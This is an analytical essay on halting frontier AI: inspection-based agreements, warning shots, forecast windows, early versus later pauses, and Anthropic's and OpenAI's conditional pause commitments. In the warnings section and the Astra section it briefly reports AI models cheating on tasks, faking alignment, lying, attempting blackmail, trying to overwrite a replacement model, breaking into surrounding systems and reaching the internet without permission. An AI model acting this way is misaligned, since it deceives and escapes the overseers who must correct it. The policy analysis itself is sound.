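The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, after which the agreement can no longer give both countries a reason to keep it. If inspection is half as expensive, the agreement lasts until month 31.8, but if it is twice as expensive, the agreement can't start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. A verified commitment by both sides to do the same safety research extends the agreement from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

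Gan stresses that the payoffs and costs are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage just by overtaking a paused leader. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out a full three-year pause while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts. If reaching that level first is what matters, the follower gains much less from this kind of cheating.

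In another way the model is too optimistic, because it assumes that a government weighs its payoffs as Gan describes. Inspections that catch 32% of cheats are enough to deter such a government. A less calculating one might start secret projects anyway, and the inspections would miss 68% of them, which is a poor safeguard if one such project could end in human extinction.

### What this means for a halt begun late

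In Gan's model, starting late reduces reaction time by at most about two months, provided that the leader keeps its advantages. Even if both countries race at full speed for the whole 18 months that the model covers, the follower would always need at least 9.9 months to catch a halted leader, which is enough time for an agreement to begin.

The leader might not keep them. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement at the original inspection cost. If the follower builds more data centres while governments wait for better evidence, an agreement that was possible at the start could become impossible. But governments could also use the wait to develop cheaper inspections. At half the original cost, these two countries could still reach an agreement.

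A late halt would also leave little time to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, and Lifland expects the safety work to take many years. In Gan's main example, the agreement would fail in less than two years. Because the growing stock of chips causes the failure, limits on making new ones would delay it. The draft agreement would track new chips but not stop companies from producing them.

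Alarm can even weaken an agreement. The threat to restart development deters cheating, but a government that expects a race to end in catastrophe will not want to carry it out. In one version of Gan's model, racing has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. At first no amount of inspection can deter cheating, because the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race. After about six months of safety research, a race is less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but by month 10.4 the follower's catch-up time is too short for the agreement to hold. The agreement is therefore stable for only about four months.

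This result depends on the cheater expecting to survive its own project. The most dangerous combination is therefore probably one terrified government and one confident one.

### Warnings from systems too weak to be dangerous

In the online supplement If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that clear evidence may never come. A superintelligence that turned against people would not make a clumsy mistake that let them shut it down. A disaster that leaves people able to respond will therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people may learn the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist tricks a model into helping with an attack, AI companies could say that the model was not smart enough to notice the trick, and that the remedy is a smarter model.

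They also doubt that warnings will grow in step with the danger. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon. Models may try to escape a little more competently each year. People will get used to hearing about these attempts, so one might seem like old news until it succeeds.

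But weaker systems have already shown plenty of warning signs. Anthropic's Claude models have cheated on programming tasks and pretended to share their developers' aims. OpenAI's o1 broke the rules of a hacking contest to win, and a later version lied and tried to overwrite the model due to replace it. Other models have tried blackmail in laboratory tests. Scher and colleagues add that models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it.

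The misbehaviour that people feared in theory appeared well before superintelligence, while the models were still weak enough to switch off. This is the best reason to think that evidence could come before lock-in. Around 2010, some people expected that the world would pay attention if an AI was caught lying to its makers or trying to escape. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the response was "a collective shrug", partly because the incidents were rare, happened in contrived tests and might have been role-play.

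That claim dates from August 2025. It has become less true since the Hugging Face attack, which hit a real company and changed some powerful people's minds.

A warning is also more useful if engineers can learn from it. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA traced the probable causes to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. It fixed these problems and later landed six crews on the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI developers cannot investigate failures this way because they do not understand how their models work inside, and can only train a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. If they are right, a run of small incidents could make the public more frightened without bringing developers much closer to a safe system.

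A warning can have an effect even if people misinterpret it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after September 11, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians who already wanted to ban superintelligence could use an unrelated AI accident in the same way. This might produce a halt, but an unstable one, because opponents could fairly say that the accident did not justify it.

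Even a warning that everyone understands may not stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. In that model, learning that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first, and a state that rates its own prospects above its rival's would speed up. A disaster matters only if it leads to rules that change what the racers stand to gain, such as liability for harm or an agreement to share the winnings. This conclusion rests largely on assuming that losing is about as bad as it can be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, states may stop if they fear a catastrophe more than defeat.

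### How the length of the window changes the odds

A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose that alarming events happen at random, on average once every two years, and that each has a 40% chance of being usable, meaning that people take it as a reason to limit AI development. If $r$ is the number of events a year, $q$ the chance that each is usable and $T$ the length of the window in years, the chance of at least one usable warning before the window closes is

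$$P = 1 - e^{-rqT}$$

With $r = 0.5$, $q = 0.4$ and a three-year window, this is about 45%. All these inputs are invented. The table gives results for other windows and for two variations.

| Window | Basic case | People are either ready for every warning or for none | A halt takes a year to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 years | 45% | 31% | 33% |
| 10 years | 86% | 40% | 83% |

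The basic case treats each event as a fresh chance to persuade people. That may be wrong, because people who dismissed one incident are likely to dismiss the next for the same reason. The third column shows an extreme version of this, assuming a 40% chance that society is ready to understand such events and that otherwise it misreads all of them. A longer window then helps much less, and the chance of a usable warning never rises above 40%. In that case, campaigners would gain more by preparing people to understand a warning than by waiting for more events.

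The last column counts only warnings that come at least a year before the window closes, because governments need time to pass laws, negotiate and find the chips. This requirement makes little difference if the window is ten years long, but it rules out any chance of a timely warning if the window is only one year. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on how governments should prepare for AI, similarly argues that institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time to build them.

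A rate of one alarming event every two years is too low for 2026, which had several. At two events a year, the chance of a usable warning within one year rises from 18% to 55%. Alarming events may also depend more on what AI can do than on how much time has passed. If so, faster progress would fit the same number of warnings into a shorter time. The basic chance of a usable warning would not change, but people would have less time to investigate, debate and act on each one.

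### How long the window might be

Nobody can say when it will become too late to stop frontier AI, but AI that can take over AI research is a reasonable milestone to watch, because limits on human researchers would then achieve much less.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November, gives the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. All the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If technical lock-in comes with the superhuman researcher, the window is at most about a year as of December 2026, and the basic case gives less than a one-in-five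 chance of a usable warning.

These forecasts have changed quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines "haven't changed much". Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. The chance of this was less than 4% in even the most aggressive August forecast. New evidence could surprise forecasters again, in either direction.

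Others expect a somewhat longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at just under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

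The researcher Ege Erdil is more sceptical. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and that he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) also argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that such an explosion is not imminent.

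In the basic case, a usable warning is very likely if the window stays open until 2040. But averaging over possible windows is more informative than assuming a single date. If a one-year window and a ten-year window are equally likely, the chance of a usable warning is about 52%, and most of the risk of not getting one comes from the short window. Erdil's 20% is therefore large enough to matter, even to a government that accepts his median. Better algorithms and the spread of chips could also close the window before AI takes over research.

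Technical lock-in could come some time before humans lose control of the future. In between, governments could no longer halt AI but could still influence how people use it. Mowshowitz uses "point of no return" for the moment when human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, and considers it unlikely but realistic that this will come in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried, and according to Mowshowitz has warned that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months.

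### Evidence that stays inside companies

The recent forecasts changed mainly because of a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests, though other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI.

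METR published this on 5 November 2026, thirteen months after the estimated start of the acceleration. If the window is only a year long, a delay that long outlasts it. The public version also omits the evidence that growth in computing power does not explain the change, so outsiders have to trust METR on a question that could decide whether governments should act.

Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along. If he is right, the evidence was available in time but people did not believe it, perhaps because the companies gain from making their models sound powerful. An independent check makes the companies' claims more credible, but a government may not have time to wait for one.

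The report is also a reason to doubt that the window is still fully open. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor. Barnett, writing before METR's report, did not think that existing models qualified. That judgment is less clearly right if AI now accounts for most of a large increase in the pace of development at one company. A halt in December 2026 might already have to restrict some uses of existing models, at least in AI research.

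A halt would still be possible, because the models with the greatest effect on research belong to a few companies, and governments can find those companies' large data centres. But it would be harder to check than a halt to training alone.

### Making the window longer

Barnett recommends several measures that governments could take before they have proof of danger, none of which would stop anyone from building a better model. They could record who owns AI chips and fit new ones with devices that report their location. They could keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, develop ways to tell training from ordinary use, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities and incidents. The United States and China could also tell each other where their large data centres are.

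These measures could lengthen the window and shorten the time needed to set up a halt. In the invented example with a three-year window, cutting that time from a year to three months raises the chance of a timely warning from 33% to 42%. Reporting rules could also help, because officials would not have to wait for a company to invite outsiders in.

Barnett describes the costs as relatively small, which is probably true of a register of chips. Carlsmith, who also wants governments to be able to restrain AI, worries more that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or unwisely give ground to authoritarian states. A government that can locate every advanced chip and see what it is being used for gains a good deal of power, even if it never orders a halt.

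## Whether an early pause helps or hurts a later one

If the chance to halt frontier AI might disappear within a year or two, a government could reasonably want to pause now, even on weak evidence. But most people who favour a pause expect the world to need another one later, when AI is more dangerous. The case for pausing now therefore depends largely on how it would affect the chance of a later pause. An early pause could serve as practice and make people readier to pause again, which would be a reason not to wait for clearer evidence. It could also use up their patience, in which case waiting would be better.

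The table assumes Tom Davidson's tenfold guess is right, so a pause now is worth 1 and a later one is worth 10. It uses invented probabilities to compare the expected values of pausing now and of waiting.

| Chance of a later pause if nobody pauses now | Wait | Pause now, which rules out a later pause | Pause now, which makes a later pause 10 percentage points likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
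| 30% | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Waiting is better only if an early pause would rule out a later one that had more than a 10% chance of happening. So waiting to make a single late attempt makes sense only if a late pause is fairly likely. People who share Dickens's doubts about late pauses would lose little by trying now. The table is based on the assumption that an early pause does no other harm, which many opponents of pausing would dispute.

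### Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, wrote a post in June 2026 answering people who say they would support a pause, but not yet. Some have the same reasons as the people Dickens answers, and others fear that an unnecessary pause would turn the public against AI safety. Many also seem to assume that society has a limited amount of "pausing credit" and should save it for when it matters.

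Grace doubts that pausing works like this. A major obstacle to a pause is that people think it is impossible, and a successful one would show them otherwise. It would also leave in place the mechanisms for another. Much of the public dislikes AI but believes that nobody can stop technological progress, so Grace expects people to become more active once they have seen institutions stop it. Stopping also takes time, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Grace thinks it unwise to try something this important for the first time when it has to work.

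One of several good objections from readers was that "pause now" could mean a cap on computing power, a moratorium on data centres or something else, and that a real pause might exempt the NSA. Another reader defended the vagueness, taking Grace to be asking whether people who would support some pause later have a good reason not to support it now. That is a fair reading, but a well-designed pause and one with a large loophole would probably have very different effects on support for the next. The post also did not say what would have to happen before a pause could end.

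Another objection was that the real limit on a pause is the lead over rivals who keep going. On this view, a company or country that stops alone does have pausing credit, in the form of lead time, but an international pause would not use it up. The reader who objected did not know anyone who thought an international pause was feasible but could last only a few months.

The most direct challenge came from a reader who argued that an early pause might look pointless. If the immediate risk was low, opponents could truthfully say that the pause had prevented very little and, if the pause was unilateral, that it had helped China catch up. The reader was about 50-50 on whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely.

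Readers also tested Grace's claim against COVID-19. One doubted that countries were better prepared for another pandemic, because many people had come to think the restrictions were a mistake. Others replied that a pause in AI research would hardly disturb ordinary life, and that Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, was a useful model for next time. Both sides may be right, since governments can get better at acting with practice even as the public becomes less willing to let them.

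The events of 2026 provide a little evidence. OpenAI was still willing to stop after its first pause, since it paused again in September, though both pauses were short and followed alarming incidents. By early December, the US government had taken no action stronger than its June restrictions, even as the models became more dangerous. The evidence from earlier technologies is also mixed. A second pause on gain-of-function research followed the first, while the pause on recombinant DNA led to looser rules.

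### Saving up for one attempt

In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman said that any willingness to pause would be "much more impactful later on", and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might disproportionately give up the chance to pause later. People who oppose an early pause sometimes cite him for the stronger view that society may get only one attempt, but he did not say this.

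Shulman mainly asks what people would do with the time a pause gives them. He expects progress to speed up enormously once AI can automate AI research. At that point, six months instead of two to make a system safe could make a huge difference, and clear evidence of AI's abilities would create more political momentum.

Shulman also worries that in a voluntary pause, the companies most concerned about AI would lose ground to the least concerned, and that the same would happen among countries. That would make the eventual race closer, so the leader would have less time to spare for safety. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, reports that he later told her he had been talking about unilateral pauses. But he also told 80,000 Hours that an early pause would be far down his list of requests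 to policymakers, because its political downsides were large relative to its benefit. He would probably still prefer a universal pause later to one now.

The argument about lead time is sound for voluntary pauses. The claim that an early pause would use up political support is more speculative, and Shulman gave no example of it happening.

Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many of them concern harm from the pause itself. Work might move to less careful countries or into the military, for example, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Four would make a later pause harder to get:

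- The pause comes too early, and people decide that it was pointless.
- Campaigners call for a pause, nobody listens, and no catastrophe happens, so people stop believing the campaigners.
- The campaign polarises opinion until governments can no longer pass careful safety policy.
- Leading AI companies and their supporters close ranks, play down the risk and push safety researchers aside.

Of the four dangers, only the danger of pausing too early is a reason to pause later instead of now. The other three come from campaigning, so they would also apply to a campaign for a pause in 2028. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, for instance by bringing in more money for safety research.

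A critic of the paper replied that a pause might have looked pointless in 2023 but probably would not in 2026. That seems right, particularly since the Hugging Face attack. The critic also complained that many items on the list describe failed pauses, which nobody is asking for. That is true, but campaigners can't choose what kind of pause they get. A government under pressure might produce a bad one, and the public would judge the idea by it.

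### The danger of a rebound

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky wanted a pause but was unsure about asking for one. He was then at the funder Open Philanthropy, and disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop making general AI more capable and stop developing the chips and algorithms most useful for doing so. He feared that campaigners would get only a partial pause.

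If governments banned large training runs but left chips and algorithms alone, developers might find ways around the ban, or governments might lift it because they felt its supporters had "cried wolf". Karnofsky thought progress could then be extraordinarily fast and the international race more intense.

By a rough calculation, the first large training run after a two-year pause could be equivalent to one 144 times as large at the start of the pause. This assumes that the stock of chips doubles every six months, giving developers 16 times as much computing power, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, or nine over the two years. Without a pause, AI might have reached the same point, but people would have had two years of intermediate models to learn from.

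A pause has to cover chips and algorithms as well to prevent a rebound, which makes it harder to pass. One of Karnofsky's readers thought a hardware pause of more than ten years would effectively dismantle Nvidia. Another thought the damage would depend on the details, since chipmakers might profit from building the monitoring equipment.

Karnofsky thought an American law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until science could put limits on the risks. He thought so even if the law did not cover chips or algorithms and was weakly enforced at first, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He guessed that a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement. If he is right,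 the effect of an early pause on a later one depends heavily on whether the early one has enough support to survive an election.

### Elmore's reply

Elmore thinks support for a pause grows as people become familiar with the idea. In her view, the people who threaten to withdraw their support if campaigners ask too soon are mostly in the AI industry and effective altruism, and never supported a pause. She also argues that campaigners cannot time their demands precisely, and that anyone who wants a pause at any point has to start asking now because public opinion changes slowly.

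Elmore is mostly talking about campaigning for a pause, while Shulman is mostly talking about the pause itself. They could both be right, because years of campaigning might build support that an ineffective pause would then waste.

Some evidence suggests that campaigning spreads the idea of a pause. An organiser of protests at AI companies recalls that hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would pause if everyone else did. Months later, a journalist asked him the same question and he answered it. The organiser also credits a protest with helping to bring about OpenAI's later statement on slowing down, but says the evidence is private. Pew's measure of public worry about AI has barely moved since 2023, despite three years of public argument about pausing. But Pew did not ask about a pause, so support for one could have grown.

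Bostrom's paper suggests a drawback to Elmore's approach. He thinks a moratorium is more likely to last too long if it comes from a broad movement against AI than if officials adopt it on technical grounds. A longer moratorium may be an advantage for campaigners who expect to need decades.

### Agreeing on the conditions first

A conditional pause is a compromise between pausing now and waiting. One contributor to a 2023 debate suggested basing the threshold for a pause on a test of whether a model could copy itself and survive without human help. If the model could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, the developer would have to stop until it could show that the associated risks would not arise.

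A conditional pause could attract people who would never support an immediate one. Someone who finds talk of catastrophe far-fetched should expect the condition never to be met. Someone who mainly wants to stay ahead of China may still accept a pause once a model is demonstrably dangerous. Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was getting people to agree that they needed to prepare for a pause, since they could revise the conditions later. The debate contributor added that a conditional pause does not require anyone to stop anything they are already doing.

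Conditional pauses are harder to explain at a protest and easier for companies to game. They can also come too late. David Manheim, another contributor, pointed out that a new law may take months or years to come into force, and that arms control talks usually take years even to begin. He could accept conditions, but wanted governments to start negotiating immediately.

Much of the delay comes from work that governments can do beforehand, such as writing the law, training inspectors and setting up the chip registers that Barnett recommends. Shulman was also enthusiastic about requiring developers to report on new powerful models, because this gives governments a chance to intervene later without slowing anyone down now. Such preparations would be most useful for an agreement with China, because a government can act quickly at home without them, as the June order against Anthropic showed.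 One of Grace's readers thought simply telling the big American companies to stop would get the United States about 80% of the way to a proper domestic pause.

Preparation does not make anyone willing to stop when a model reaches the threshold. A company may decide that the test was flawed, or that it can't stop while rivals continue. A government can repeal its own law. And if the threshold is set too high, a model may reach it only after a halt has become technically impossible to enforce.

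### Whether companies kept their promises

Anthropic published the first of these commitments, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable. If the company could not keep up with those safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

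Anthropic kept the less expensive part of this commitment. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It was often unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, but applied the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. It added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models alone. Semafor's *Anthropic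 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive objecting to unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

A law binding every company would deal with the objection about competitors, but it would not make the tests any clearer. Legislators who wanted a conditional pause would have to decide what happens when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake will usually be able to find some uncertainty in the results.

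*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on LessWrong, acknowledges that Anthropic made it easy to believe the old policy bound it to pause even if nobody else did. A critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider the change a broken commitment, and that some now think AI companies' safety promises are worthless. Breaking a promise to pause may therefore discourage later agreements more than an early pause would.

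OpenAI made a more explicit commitment in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If a model reached a "Critical" level of skill at cyberattacks, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Roughly, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule this out for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

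Three weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. On 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It then released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

This is the best evidence so far that a conditional commitment can work. OpenAI had chosen the threshold long before and acted within a day of deciding that Astra might have reached it. The new safeguards were also expensive. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covered. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI designed that test, and another of its agents got onto the internet without permission nineteen days after the company declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

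The commitment also left OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company decided which work had to stop and whether its own safeguards were good enough. The framework also allowed it to weaken those safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed stricter than the rival.

OpenAI has promised a similar halt if AI becomes able to improve itself without human researchers. One sign would be a generation of progress taking a fifth as long as it did in 2024, sustained for several months. Three months would then bring as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 pace, so the chance to halt in time might pass before anyone was sure that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI would also count a superhuman AI researcher as reaching it, which could give earlier notice. But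 stopping would then mean giving up the fastest progress the company had ever made, with much more money at stake than during the three weeks in August.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has the same weakness, because the company that made the rule can change it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had already revised the policy at least four times by February 2026. Laws in California and New York now require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise, but these laws don't require a company to stop development.
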